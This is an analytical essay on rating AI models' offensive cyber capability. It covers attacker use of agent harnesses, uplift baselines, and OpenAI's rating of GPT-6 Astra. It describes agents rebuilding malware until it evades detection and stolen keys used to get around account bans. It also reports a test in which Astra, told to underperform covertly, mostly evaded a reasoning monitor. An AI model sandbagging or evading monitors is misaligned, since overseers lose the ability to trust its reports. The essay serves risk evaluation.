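Google's reports suggest that attackers adopted agents quickly during 2026. In February, Google saw attackers only beginning to take an interest in them. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described AI use on an industrial scale. Groups linked to China and North Korea were interested in using AI to find flaws, but when Google first found a zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI, it attributed the exploit to criminals. In September, SecurityBrief reported that a China-linked espionage group had tried to use Google's Gemini to design an automated system for probing networks, but this doesn't show that the group had a working system.

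*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-linked groups and criminals were increasingly using harnesses with several agents by November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system used in that attack gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. The attackers' use of Russian does not show that they worked for a state, and spies who want to stay hidden would usually avoid such a noisy tool.

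Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains a better-documented state case. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The attackers had automated most of their operation, from preparing deceptive emails to stealing data. Some of their agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if a product did, modified and rebuilt the malware until that product no longer detected it. The human operator mainly revised the agents' instructions.

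The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took email from at least eight organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Microsoft had already described the part of the operation that reached travellers through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026. Microsoft's description independently supports Anthropic's account of how the attackers stole data and delivered their software, but not its account of what the AI did.

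This Russian system is closer to what the second premise describes than the 2025 system is, because its operators kept refining it as they used it. But its most distinctive part helped the group avoid detection, and a rating based only on tests of finding and exploiting flaws would miss that use.

Anthropic also found a system for discovering zero-days, run by Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Its agents examined the software of network devices and security products, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the operators' own lab. The system kept working while the operators were away. One part produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

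It is unclear whether these operators worked for a state. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and part of it collected public material on topics that matter to Chinese intelligence. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive security, and the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. The group also had far fewer people than an OC4 operation. If students could build a system for finding zero-days, the argument holds even if no state was involved.

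No state is publicly known to have assigned 100 people to work on an AI hacking system for a year. This is only weak evidence that none has, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. If five such systems existed, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that the public knew of none would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

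### Systems that anyone can download

An attacker who cannot build a system may be able to use one that somebody else has published, and authors have little control over a system after publishing it. ARTEX is an open-source harness that coordinates several hacking agents. Its author withdrew it on October 8, 2026, but modified copies and a paid edition were still in use in November, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, so downloading such a tool can be risky for the attacker too.

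A China-linked group began a large campaign with ARTEX nine days after the withdrawal. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report on the campaign by the security company CrowdStrike. In 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, mainly using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A human operator directed the agents, which shared what they learned, changed course when blocked and avoided computers with certain defences. We cannot infer how many attacks succeeded from the number of organisations attacked.

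Running a published system can be cheap even when it uses a lot of text. In one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) for planning alone, which would cost $700 at a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens.

This campaign supports the argument's conclusion but weakens one of its premises. A state-linked group attacked through an engineered system, as the argument implies, but it did not need to do most of the engineering itself. Other attackers can also avoid most of the engineering. Anthropic found criminals and a politically motivated hacker using public harnesses such as PentAGI. The hacker, apparently working alone, tracked 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

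The publication of expert-engineered systems also affects developers who leave states out of their threat models. A novice who downloads one of these systems can benefit from months of expert work, so tests of what novices can do should include published systems. This applies only to systems that novices can run, which excludes most of those from the AI Cyber Challenge.

Building a new system also seems to be getting easier. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used several agents to build and launch a large operation to steal passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Townsend (2026) describes the same trend in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. But stealing credentials on a large scale is much easier than finding zero-days in hardened systems, so the six-hour figure is weak evidence of how quickly someone could build a system for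 the most dangerous attacks.

### Access to the model

The second premise holds only if a state can use the model, or a similar one, for the months it spends building a system around it. This is easy with an open-weight model. If the developer keeps the parameters private, the attacker has to send every test through the developer's servers, where monitoring may reveal the project. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic mapped the operation over ten days and banned the accounts as it found them.

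Attackers can get around such bans for a time by using other people's accounts. Anthropic found that one hacker's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys. The newest models were harder to obtain. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and one criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model and failed. But Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects, so other attackers may have succeeded unnoticed.

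A state could also develop its system with an available model and switch to a restricted one later. Wiz's tests showed large differences between pairings of harness and model, which suggests that the harness might work badly with the new model at first. But most of its tool connections, records and automatic checks would already exist, and adapting them could take much less time than building them. Restricted access therefore delays the engineering more than it prevents it, especially if an open-weight model is nearly as good.

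A state that stole the parameters would not face this delay and could adapt its system for as long as it liked.

### What the rating should protect against

The third premise, that a rating should reflect what attackers could achieve, follows from the purpose of a rating, which is to help developers choose safeguards. Those safeguards have to work against attackers who can use better software than the testers did. If a developer expects a state to build such software but ignores it in the rating, the safeguards would be too weak.

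However, different safeguards protect against different attackers. The security around a model's parameters has to stop the groups most able to steal them, including states, so it makes sense to assume an attacker with OC4-level engineering when deciding how strong that security should be. Refusals and account monitoring apply to everyone, and most people who try to misuse a public service have far fewer resources. If a model refuses too often, a state can switch to an open-weight model, while an ordinary defender may just lose a useful tool.

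A single rating for all safeguards hides this difference. A developer could accept the third premise and still make different assumptions about engineering for theft protection and for public access. The premise also leaves out what a state could achieve without the model, which matters because states already employ skilled hackers.

### Three meanings of "the best system"

The conclusion tells a rater to assume engineering, but "the best system the model enables" can have three meanings. Let S(m, h) be the share of a fixed set of targets that model m can exploit inside harness h. The three readings differ only in which harnesses they allow:

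*best existing system = the highest S(m, h) among harnesses that exist now*

*best system for attacker a by time t = the highest S(m, h) among harnesses that a could build or obtain by t*

*best conceivable system = the upper limit of S(m, h) over all possible harnesses*

The best conceivable score cannot be lower than the other two. The best existing system may be better or worse than an attacker's. A security company may have a private system that a small state could not match or steal, while a large state might build something better than any existing system.

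A rater can test a model in existing expert-engineered systems, except the secret ones. The result can become outdated quickly, because attackers keep working after the test and better tools can raise a score sharply, as they did in Project Naptime. A rating based on the best existing system can also exaggerate the danger from an attacker who lacks access to it.

The second reading is a forecast of what a particular attacker could build, such as the best system an OC4 group could produce within a year of getting the model. Testers can seldom do that much work themselves. Five testers working for two weeks supply 10 person-weeks, while 100 people working for a year supply 5,200. The rater therefore has to extrapolate from smaller efforts.

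Suppose that testers reach a success rate of 30 per cent after one person-month of engineering, 42 per cent after 4 and 50 per cent after 16. If every further quadrupling of effort adds 8 percentage points, a system with 1,024 person-months of work (about 85 person-years, close to an OC4 operation) would reach 74 per cent. If the gains keep shrinking by a third each time, as they did from 12 points to 8, it would reach only about 61 per cent. That range is wide, but a rater can work with it, and more tests would narrow it.

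The same three results give almost no information about the best conceivable system. If each gain were a third smaller than the last, the score would never exceed 66 per cent. If the gains stayed constant, it would eventually reach 100. No finite series of tests can rule out a better harness, so tests can give only a lower limit for the third reading. Read literally, "conceivable" would also allow a harness that already contains the finished exploits, which is the same problem that makes absolute capability too broad for a rating.

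The argument supports at most the second reading. Its premises concern attackers with limited people and time, so they do not justify assuming a system that nobody could build within those limits, or counting every engineered result in full. If a technology company with thousands of engineers gets a high score from a private system, an OC3 group may be unable to match it, and a rating for that group should be lower.

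The forecast period should depend on how long attackers will have the model. A developer that can restrict a model at short notice might forecast a few months ahead and then update the rating. An open-weight model may remain in use for years, and attackers will have newer models to help them write better harnesses for it.

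## How much a model adds for an attacker who is already skilled

A forecast of the best system a state could build doesn't show how much the model would add to what the state can already do. A state that can put 100 people to work on an AI hacking system for a year also employs people who can break into networks without one. It may also have its own stock of zero-days and years of practice with conventional tools. The attackers most able to build the system may therefore need the model least, and a rating that assumes their engineering would count harm they could have done without it. This objection is serious because it applies even if states can afford the engineering.

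### The choice of baseline

For a rating, uplift can be measured as a difference in expected harm, meaning the average harm over all the ways events might go:

*uplift of model m for attacker a = expected harm if a can use m − expected harm if a uses the best alternative available to a*

How much a model adds depends on what the attacker would otherwise use, as the invented figures from the crossed comparison of models and harnesses show. Experts using the engineered system exploit 80 per cent of the test flaws with the new model and 40 per cent with the old one. Suppose they exploit 25 per cent with conventional tools alone. A novice limited to a standard harness exploits 30 per cent with the new model, 5 per cent with the old one and none without AI. Suppose also that the old model is the best open-weight model, and that a rival company sells a model with which the experts exploit 75 per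 cent and the novice 28 per cent.

| Best alternative | Gain for the experts | Gain for the novice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 55 points | 30 points |
| Best open-weight model | 40 points | 25 points |
| Rival's product | 5 points | 2 points |

On these numbers the objection fails, because the experts' success rate rises by more than the novice's whichever baseline is used. The added harm depends on the number of extra successes, so the size of the increase matters more than the ratio, which is sixfold for the novice over the old model and only twofold for the experts.

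A model's uplift should be measured against the tools the attacker could otherwise get. A baseline of no AI is therefore wrong for anyone who can download an open-weight model. Another company's model is a fair baseline only if the attacker could use it for the whole attack, and that company may refuse the requests or ban the account. The baseline also changes as other models improve. If an open-weight model catches up after nine months, the new model's uplift lasts nine months.

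Different numbers would support the objection. Suppose the experts already exploit 60 per cent of the flaws with conventional tools and 70 per cent with the old model in their system. The new model then gives the experts 10 points more than the old one, and still adds 25 for the novice. A rater can't work out by logic alone which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

The group that gains more points does not necessarily add more harm, because harm also depends on the number of attacks and the cost of each success. Suppose 20 state groups each make 50 attacks a year, and a success costs the victim $2 million. Suppose 10,000 novices make two attacks each, and a success costs $50,000. If the success rates above are the chances that an attack works, then under the first set of numbers the new model gives the states 400 more successes than the old one, causing $800 million in damage, and gives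 the novices 5,000 more, causing $250 million. Under the second set, the damage added by the states falls to $200 million, which is less than the novices add. If the novices could download the engineered system, they would gain 40 points from the new model under the first set, and the damage they add would rise to $400 million.

There are few measurements of how much a model helps skilled attackers. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems found 22 flaws that conventional fuzzing had missed, but people working by hand for months might have found some of them. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system's kernel and built working exploits. Such flaws are hard for professionals to find, so the model probably helped the experts. To measure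 how much, OpenAI would need a second team of equal skill working on the same targets without the model.

### Why skill can reduce uplift or increase it

An attack usually takes several steps, and one failure can end it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first four but a 20 per cent chance of completing the fifth, or about 13 per cent overall. An expert has a 90 per cent chance at each step, or about 59 per cent overall. A model that completes the fifth step 95 per cent of the time raises both to about 62 per cent. The novice gains 49 percentage points and the expert gains 3, which is consistent with the objection.

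The result can reverse against a hardened target. If the fifth step is finding a zero-day, the expert might also succeed at it only 20 per cent of the time. The expert then gains the 49 points. The novice might have only an even chance at each of the other four steps, so their chance of completing the attack rises from about 1 per cent to 6. A model that helps with one very hard step is most useful to people who can already do the rest. The objection is therefore weakest for the attacks in OpenAI's Critical conditions, which even skilled groups find difficult.

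### Estimates for attackers of different skill

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on such differences. They built nine attack scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states, and calculated the expected economic damage in each:

*annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

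The chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each necessary step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that covers 14 kinds of activity, from reconnaissance to the final damage. They first estimated each factor assuming attackers get no real help from AI, then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

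The table shows the direction of the change for AI at the level of October 2025. It uses RAND's categories, from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5 (the strongest).

| Attackers | Scenario | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Diverting invoice payments through deceptive emails | Rises, by the largest factor of the nine |
| OC2 | Stealing data for extortion | Rises |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell | Rises |
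| OC3 | Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Falls |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small electricity network | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity network | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Falls |

Murray and colleagues found no consistent relation between skill and uplift across the nine scenarios. The top and bottom rows seem to support the objection, since amateurs gain the most and the best state hackers (OC5) lose, but the fall for OC5 partly results from how the researchers made the estimates.

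Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to give two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected total harm to rise much more, in some cases more than ten times as much.

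The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 would mislead elite hackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can by itself lower an average. Suppose an espionage operation has a 90 per cent chance of doing $10 million of damage and a 10 per cent chance of doing $500 million. The expected damage is $59 million. An estimator who replaces this with a narrow range around $10 million cuts the expected damage by more than four fifths without giving any reason why attacks would do less harm.

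A real state could also stop using a model that slowed it down. An attacker who can choose the best option has negative uplift only by mistake, for instance by trusting findings the model invented. The OC5 estimate is therefore poor evidence that states gain nothing.

The method also measures different kinds of uplift separately. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks. The two largest volume uplifts were for the amateurs' emails and the OC2 data thefts. A third kind, target uplift, occurs when AI lets attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. The researchers saw no clear sign of it for ransomware, but in the sabotage scenarios the number of attackers targeting large networks grew faster than the number targeting small ones.

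These estimates are already old. Murray and colleagues also modeled an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and the estimated total harm was significantly higher. For sabotage of a large electricity network, the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that this stronger AI probably could. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical, so the estimates for the stronger AI are probably the better guide to 2026. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions tend to raise the estimates.

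The baseline here is a world without useful AI, so to rate a new model, a developer would also need to subtract the harm that existing models already add. If AI in general raised the harm in a scenario from $100 million to $300 million a year, and the best open-weight model accounted for $180 million of that rise, the new model would add $20 million. The developer could also enter a benchmark score from an engineered system, but only for attackers who could build or obtain that system.

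### What the steps of an attack cost

A model can help attackers without raising their chance of success, because it may let them carry out the same attack with less time, effort or money. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could drastically reduce the resources needed for attack stages that used to take a lot of time or expertise.

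To find those stages, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI, to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The researchers converted the working days into money at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it used at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources. Weaponisation, which includes writing the exploit or malicious program, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks. It averaged 36 per cent of the resources and about $207,000, or five months of one expert's time. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19 per cent and about $45,000.

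A model can add only limited throughput by making one phase of an attack cheaper, because the attacker still has to pay for the others. If AI made weaponisation free and the other phases cost the same, an attack would cost 64 per cent as much as before, and a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. For the same budget to pay for ten times as many, AI would have to cut the total cost of an attack by 90 per cent, which means making nearly every phase cheaper.

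How much the same saving matters depends on the attacker's budget. For an OC4 operation with $10 million, $207,000 is about 2 per cent. A lone professional with $10,000 could not have paid it, but removing that cost may still not make the attack affordable. If the whole attack costs $500,000, the attacker would still have to pay $320,000 even if weaponisation were free. Cheaper exploits might matter most to groups in between, such as a criminal gang that could afford everything except the exploit.

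The cost estimates are rough. Only one expert made the initial estimate for six of the attacks, and one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the likelihood of each step than on its cost, because they think likelihood may apply to more kinds of risk. But cost can reflect a model's benefit to skilled attackers even when they would have succeeded without it.

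Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not give them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion was reasonable given their test, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges with 30 commands for each. It no longer holds for the strongest models, and a better harness might have raised Gemini's score even at the time.

### From test scores to real attacks

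A high benchmark score does not show whether attackers will use the ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers too often treat success on a benchmark as direct evidence of danger. They say a risk assessment must also consider whether attackers would adopt the method, which depends on its cost, its scale, the skill it takes and whether it evades defences. It must then estimate the damage, which depends on who adopts the method and whether it allows new kinds of attack.

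Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models were writing good phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reports that year. An industry group recorded a sudden drop in phishing and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held attackers back.

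Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked three models from 2024 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The models complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the questions and answered 33 to 55 per cent correctly. The researchers still judged the risk moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques for people who already had some knowledge but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

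The phishing example fits poorly with the estimate that amateurs sending deceptive emails gain the most from AI, although Swanda co-wrote both papers. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the example concerns reports from 2023, while the estimate is simulated and covers better models that also collect information about each victim. But a record of actual attacks, even an old one, should make a rater cautious about the estimate.

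The criticism that a benchmark score needs a baseline still holds, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend measuring what attackers could do without AI and with the tools they already have. Their doubts about adoption are less convincing now, because by late 2026 Anthropic, Google and CrowdStrike had all described attackers who ran much of an operation through agents. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that broad testing can give early warning of abilities that nobody uses yet, which is a good reason to keep running engineered tests even when the results are weak evidence of present harm.

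They note that agent systems often take "immense skill to build", which counts against the original objection. While that remains true, only skilled attackers get the engineered system's 80 per cent, and novices get 30 per cent. Published systems weaken this advantage. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes a small case study in which one such system, Cybersecurity AI, made it easier for a novice to start on hacking exercises by providing an overview and guidance. But practice exercises are much easier than hardened targets, and the study did not compare the novice's gain with an expert's.

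### Few experts, many attacks

A model may help a state that is short of skilled hackers, even if those hackers learn nothing from it. Suppose the state has 50 experts, each of whom can run four operations a year with a 40 per cent chance of success. Together they run 200 operations a year, of which 80 succeed. If agents do most of the work and each expert can supervise 20 operations a year, the total rises to 1,000. Even if the chance of success falls to 30 per cent, 300 operations now succeed. A test that measured only the success rate would show a decline and miss the increase in successful operations.

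The supervision time in this example is plausible. In one part of the 2025 campaign run through Claude, the human operator needed only minutes to review hours of the model's work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do.

But attackers may run into other limits as they launch more attacks. In the nine scenarios of Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of the change in harm, partly because the simulated experts expected more attacks to attract the police and to exceed what the attackers' infrastructure could handle. A state has less to fear from the police, but a spy agency may have only a few hundred targets worth attacking, and an easily detected campaign can expose methods it wants to keep secret. Launching more attacks probably helps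 more with theft and sabotage than with careful espionage.

A rating based only on full automation could miss this kind of uplift. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High level for requiring "automating" attacks, since AI might massively boost human hackers before it can replace them. But the definition covers removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including" by automation, which leaves some room for other ways to reach the level. A model that let 50 experts do the work of 250 would arguably qualify.

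### When every developer's addition looks small

Measuring each model against its rivals can also hide a large combined effect. Suppose several companies release eight models in turn, and each model raises the experts' success rate by 5 percentage points, taking it from 40 to 80 per cent overall. Every company can truthfully say that each of its models added little. If two companies release equally strong models on the same day, each could claim to have added nothing, because attackers could have used the other's model.

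A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses one in its "net new" criterion, which helps decide what kinds of capability the company tracks. An outcome is net new if frontier AI makes it possible and people could not achieve it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The comparison covers the scale of the outcome, who causes it and what it costs, so an attack that states could already carry out in 2021 can still be net new if AI lets a small gang do it, or lets a state do it far more often.

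OpenAI applies the criterion to whole categories of risk and does not repeat it in the cyber levels. Its High level for biological and chemical weapons requires a model to give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, but it defines the cyber levels without a baseline or any reference to the attacker's skill. A model that automated attacks on hardened targets would therefore reach the High level for cyber even if it added little for state attackers.

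Fixed baselines have the opposite weakness. Measured against a 2021 baseline, a mediocre model released in 2030 might seem to add 30 points, even though anyone could download a better one by then. A fixed baseline measures how far AI has raised the danger, while a current one measures how much harm a developer could prevent by restricting its model alone. Developers acting together could prevent more than the sum of what each could prevent alone. With the two equal models, either company would prevent nothing by restricting only its own, but both together would prevent the full gain.

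If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI could still lower its safeguards to just above a careless rival's level. How far it lowers them therefore depends largely on how strictly it judges the overall risk, and it can overlook a series of small increases.

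## How current frameworks and evaluators treat engineered systems

Whether a rating accounts for expert engineering depends on what the developer has promised and how it tests. A company can promise to test its models as a skilled attacker would and still run the tests in an ordinary coding assistant. OpenAI is the most informative case because it has published a detailed rule on elicitation and, in September 2026, gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical cyber rating.

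### OpenAI's rule on elicitation

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI aims for tests that come close to showing everything the attacker in its threat model could get a model to do. Testers should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the "best presently-available scaffolds" (harnesses). Their effort should match the high end of what attackers are likely to manage, given the access those attackers will have. For example, if OpenAI planned to release a model's parameters, its testers should fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

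This rule is close to the position that ratings should assume expert engineering, but it doesn't distinguish the best system that exists now from the best that a particular attacker could build. OpenAI also doesn't say to whom the harness must be available, so the rule could mean the best harness that OpenAI owns, the best that anyone sells, or the best that anyone has built.

OpenAI partly makes up for this by treating any single round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do. It takes this uncertainty into account in its assessments, and promises to watch for better methods and reassess its evaluations when needed. However, the framework sets no margin for future improvements. Two raters could agree that a score of 30 per cent is a lower limit, yet one could rate the model as if the true figure were 40 per cent and the other as if it were 70.

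Because OpenAI begins with automated evaluations, a weak harness could end the assessment before any expert has worked with the model. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached the High or Critical level. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached either level and recommend nothing further. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a test by an outside company.

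OpenAI's framework covers some systems as well as models. OpenAI must assess any agentic system it deploys, even only to its own staff, that substantially advances what AI can do. New features or access to fine-tuning can also require a new assessment. If OpenAI built a hacking system that far outperformed the model in a standard harness, it would have to assess that system. If a security company built the same system around the same model, this provision would not apply, because OpenAI would have deployed nothing new. Only OpenAI's general promise to watch for better methods would still apply.

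### The promised rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* later reported that the company was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. However, OpenAI rated Astra before finishing the rewrite.

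The new version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, although OpenAI has published several related documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law. When announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and OpenAI was still developing a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company contains and monitors models from research to release. The elicitation rule of April 2025 therefore appears to be OpenAI's newest.

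One Critical condition in the framework refers to a "tool-augmented" model that can find and exploit zero-days, but when OpenAI restated the condition in September 2026, it wrote only "the model". The change probably means little, because OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra can find and exploit zero-days "with the right tools and access".

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from automated benchmarks, long tests that OpenAI's experts supervised, and an outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. OpenAI had retired two older cyber benchmarks because models had become too good at them for the scores to be informative.

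Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. This score exaggerates the model's reliability, because each of the 41 flaws counts as fully solved if any of five attempts takes control of the program. A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still score about 97 per cent on average (1 − 0.5⁵), even without credit for partial progress.

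OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw in the engine and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and exploited two zero-days (previously unknown flaws). These results are better evidence of skill, since Astra cannot have memorised flaws that were not yet public.

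The most important evidence comes from the expert-led tests on widely used, hardened software. Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, with web access and up to 64 subagents that could each take on part of the work. It received a goal, the target's source code and compiled versions, and common tools such as debuggers. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give the model any knowledge or ideas, or to influence the direction of its research.

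In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days and combine exploits into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web content from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. OpenAI said in its earlier announcement that the attack could run commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file.

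In the operating system test, which used a hardened configuration, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several zero-days and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would first need another way to run code on that machine, so this exploit is only one part of a remote attack.

Codex is a standard harness because OpenAI did not build or tune it for hacking. The tests still used a great deal of computation. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the 41-hour browser test, they would have run for a total of 2,624 agent-hours, or about 66 forty-hour weeks. OpenAI does not report what this cost, but an attacker with access to the model could buy the same computation without hiring a security expert.

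The dispute over who deserves credit mostly doesn't apply to the Astra rating, because no security engineers had spent months on the harness and the people in the room could not contribute ideas. Someone who thinks engineered results measure the engineers rather than the model could still accept the rating.

The same set-up would give much weaker evidence if a model failed. If Astra had not broken into either target, OpenAI would have learned only that the model could not do so in Codex without expert ideas. A state could supply those ideas and a system better suited to hacking. Under the framework, OpenAI should measure the high end of what attackers would extract from a model, but the cyber section of the system card describes no test in a system that security experts had built and tuned for hacking. This omission doesn't affect the rating of a model that reaches the highest level anyway,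 but it could make the rating too low for a model that falls just short.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to use Codex. Wiz's tests found large differences between pairings, which suggests that an engineered system tuned to another company's model might have worked badly with Astra. Expert help would also have made it harder to judge whether Astra could act alone, which the Critical conditions are about. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that different harnesses, longer runs or fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its tests did.

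It is less certain that the evidence meets the condition as written. The condition requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI gives details for only two hardened targets in its expert-led tests. It does not report how many other targets it tried or how many runs failed. On Sandbox Bench, a test of 22 software components like those in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke into 10 and Sol into 1. Nearly all of the flaws they exploited were zero-days, but these results do not show success against hardened critical systems.

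One could defend the rating by applying the lower-limit principle. If a model with no expert help breaks a hardened browser in under two days, a skilled team that builds a better harness could probably use it to break more such targets. On this reasoning, engineered performance affects the rating as a forecast. OpenAI does not say that it reasoned this way.

A model could also hide its ability on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly. A Critical rating would still stand, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. But if a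 future model gets a low score, a better harness would not rule out deliberate underperformance, so raters will need other evidence that the model was trying.

### Irregular's outside test

Irregular tested Astra on three sets of tasks in isolated environments without public internet access. The table adds the two OpenAI tests for which the system card gives exact figures for both models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
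|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Break into current software and devices with no planted flaw | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks with several stages | 59% on average | 27% on average |
| Atomic Challenges: network attacks (Irregular) | Complete short, well-defined tasks | 100% | 94% |
| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | Complete short, well-defined tasks | 100% | 85% |
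| Atomic Challenges: evasion (Irregular) | Complete short, well-defined tasks | 52% | 51% |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out what compiled programs do, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break into software components, mostly through zero-days | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

FrontierCyber is the most relevant of these to the Critical level, because its targets are real products with no planted vulnerabilities. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI.

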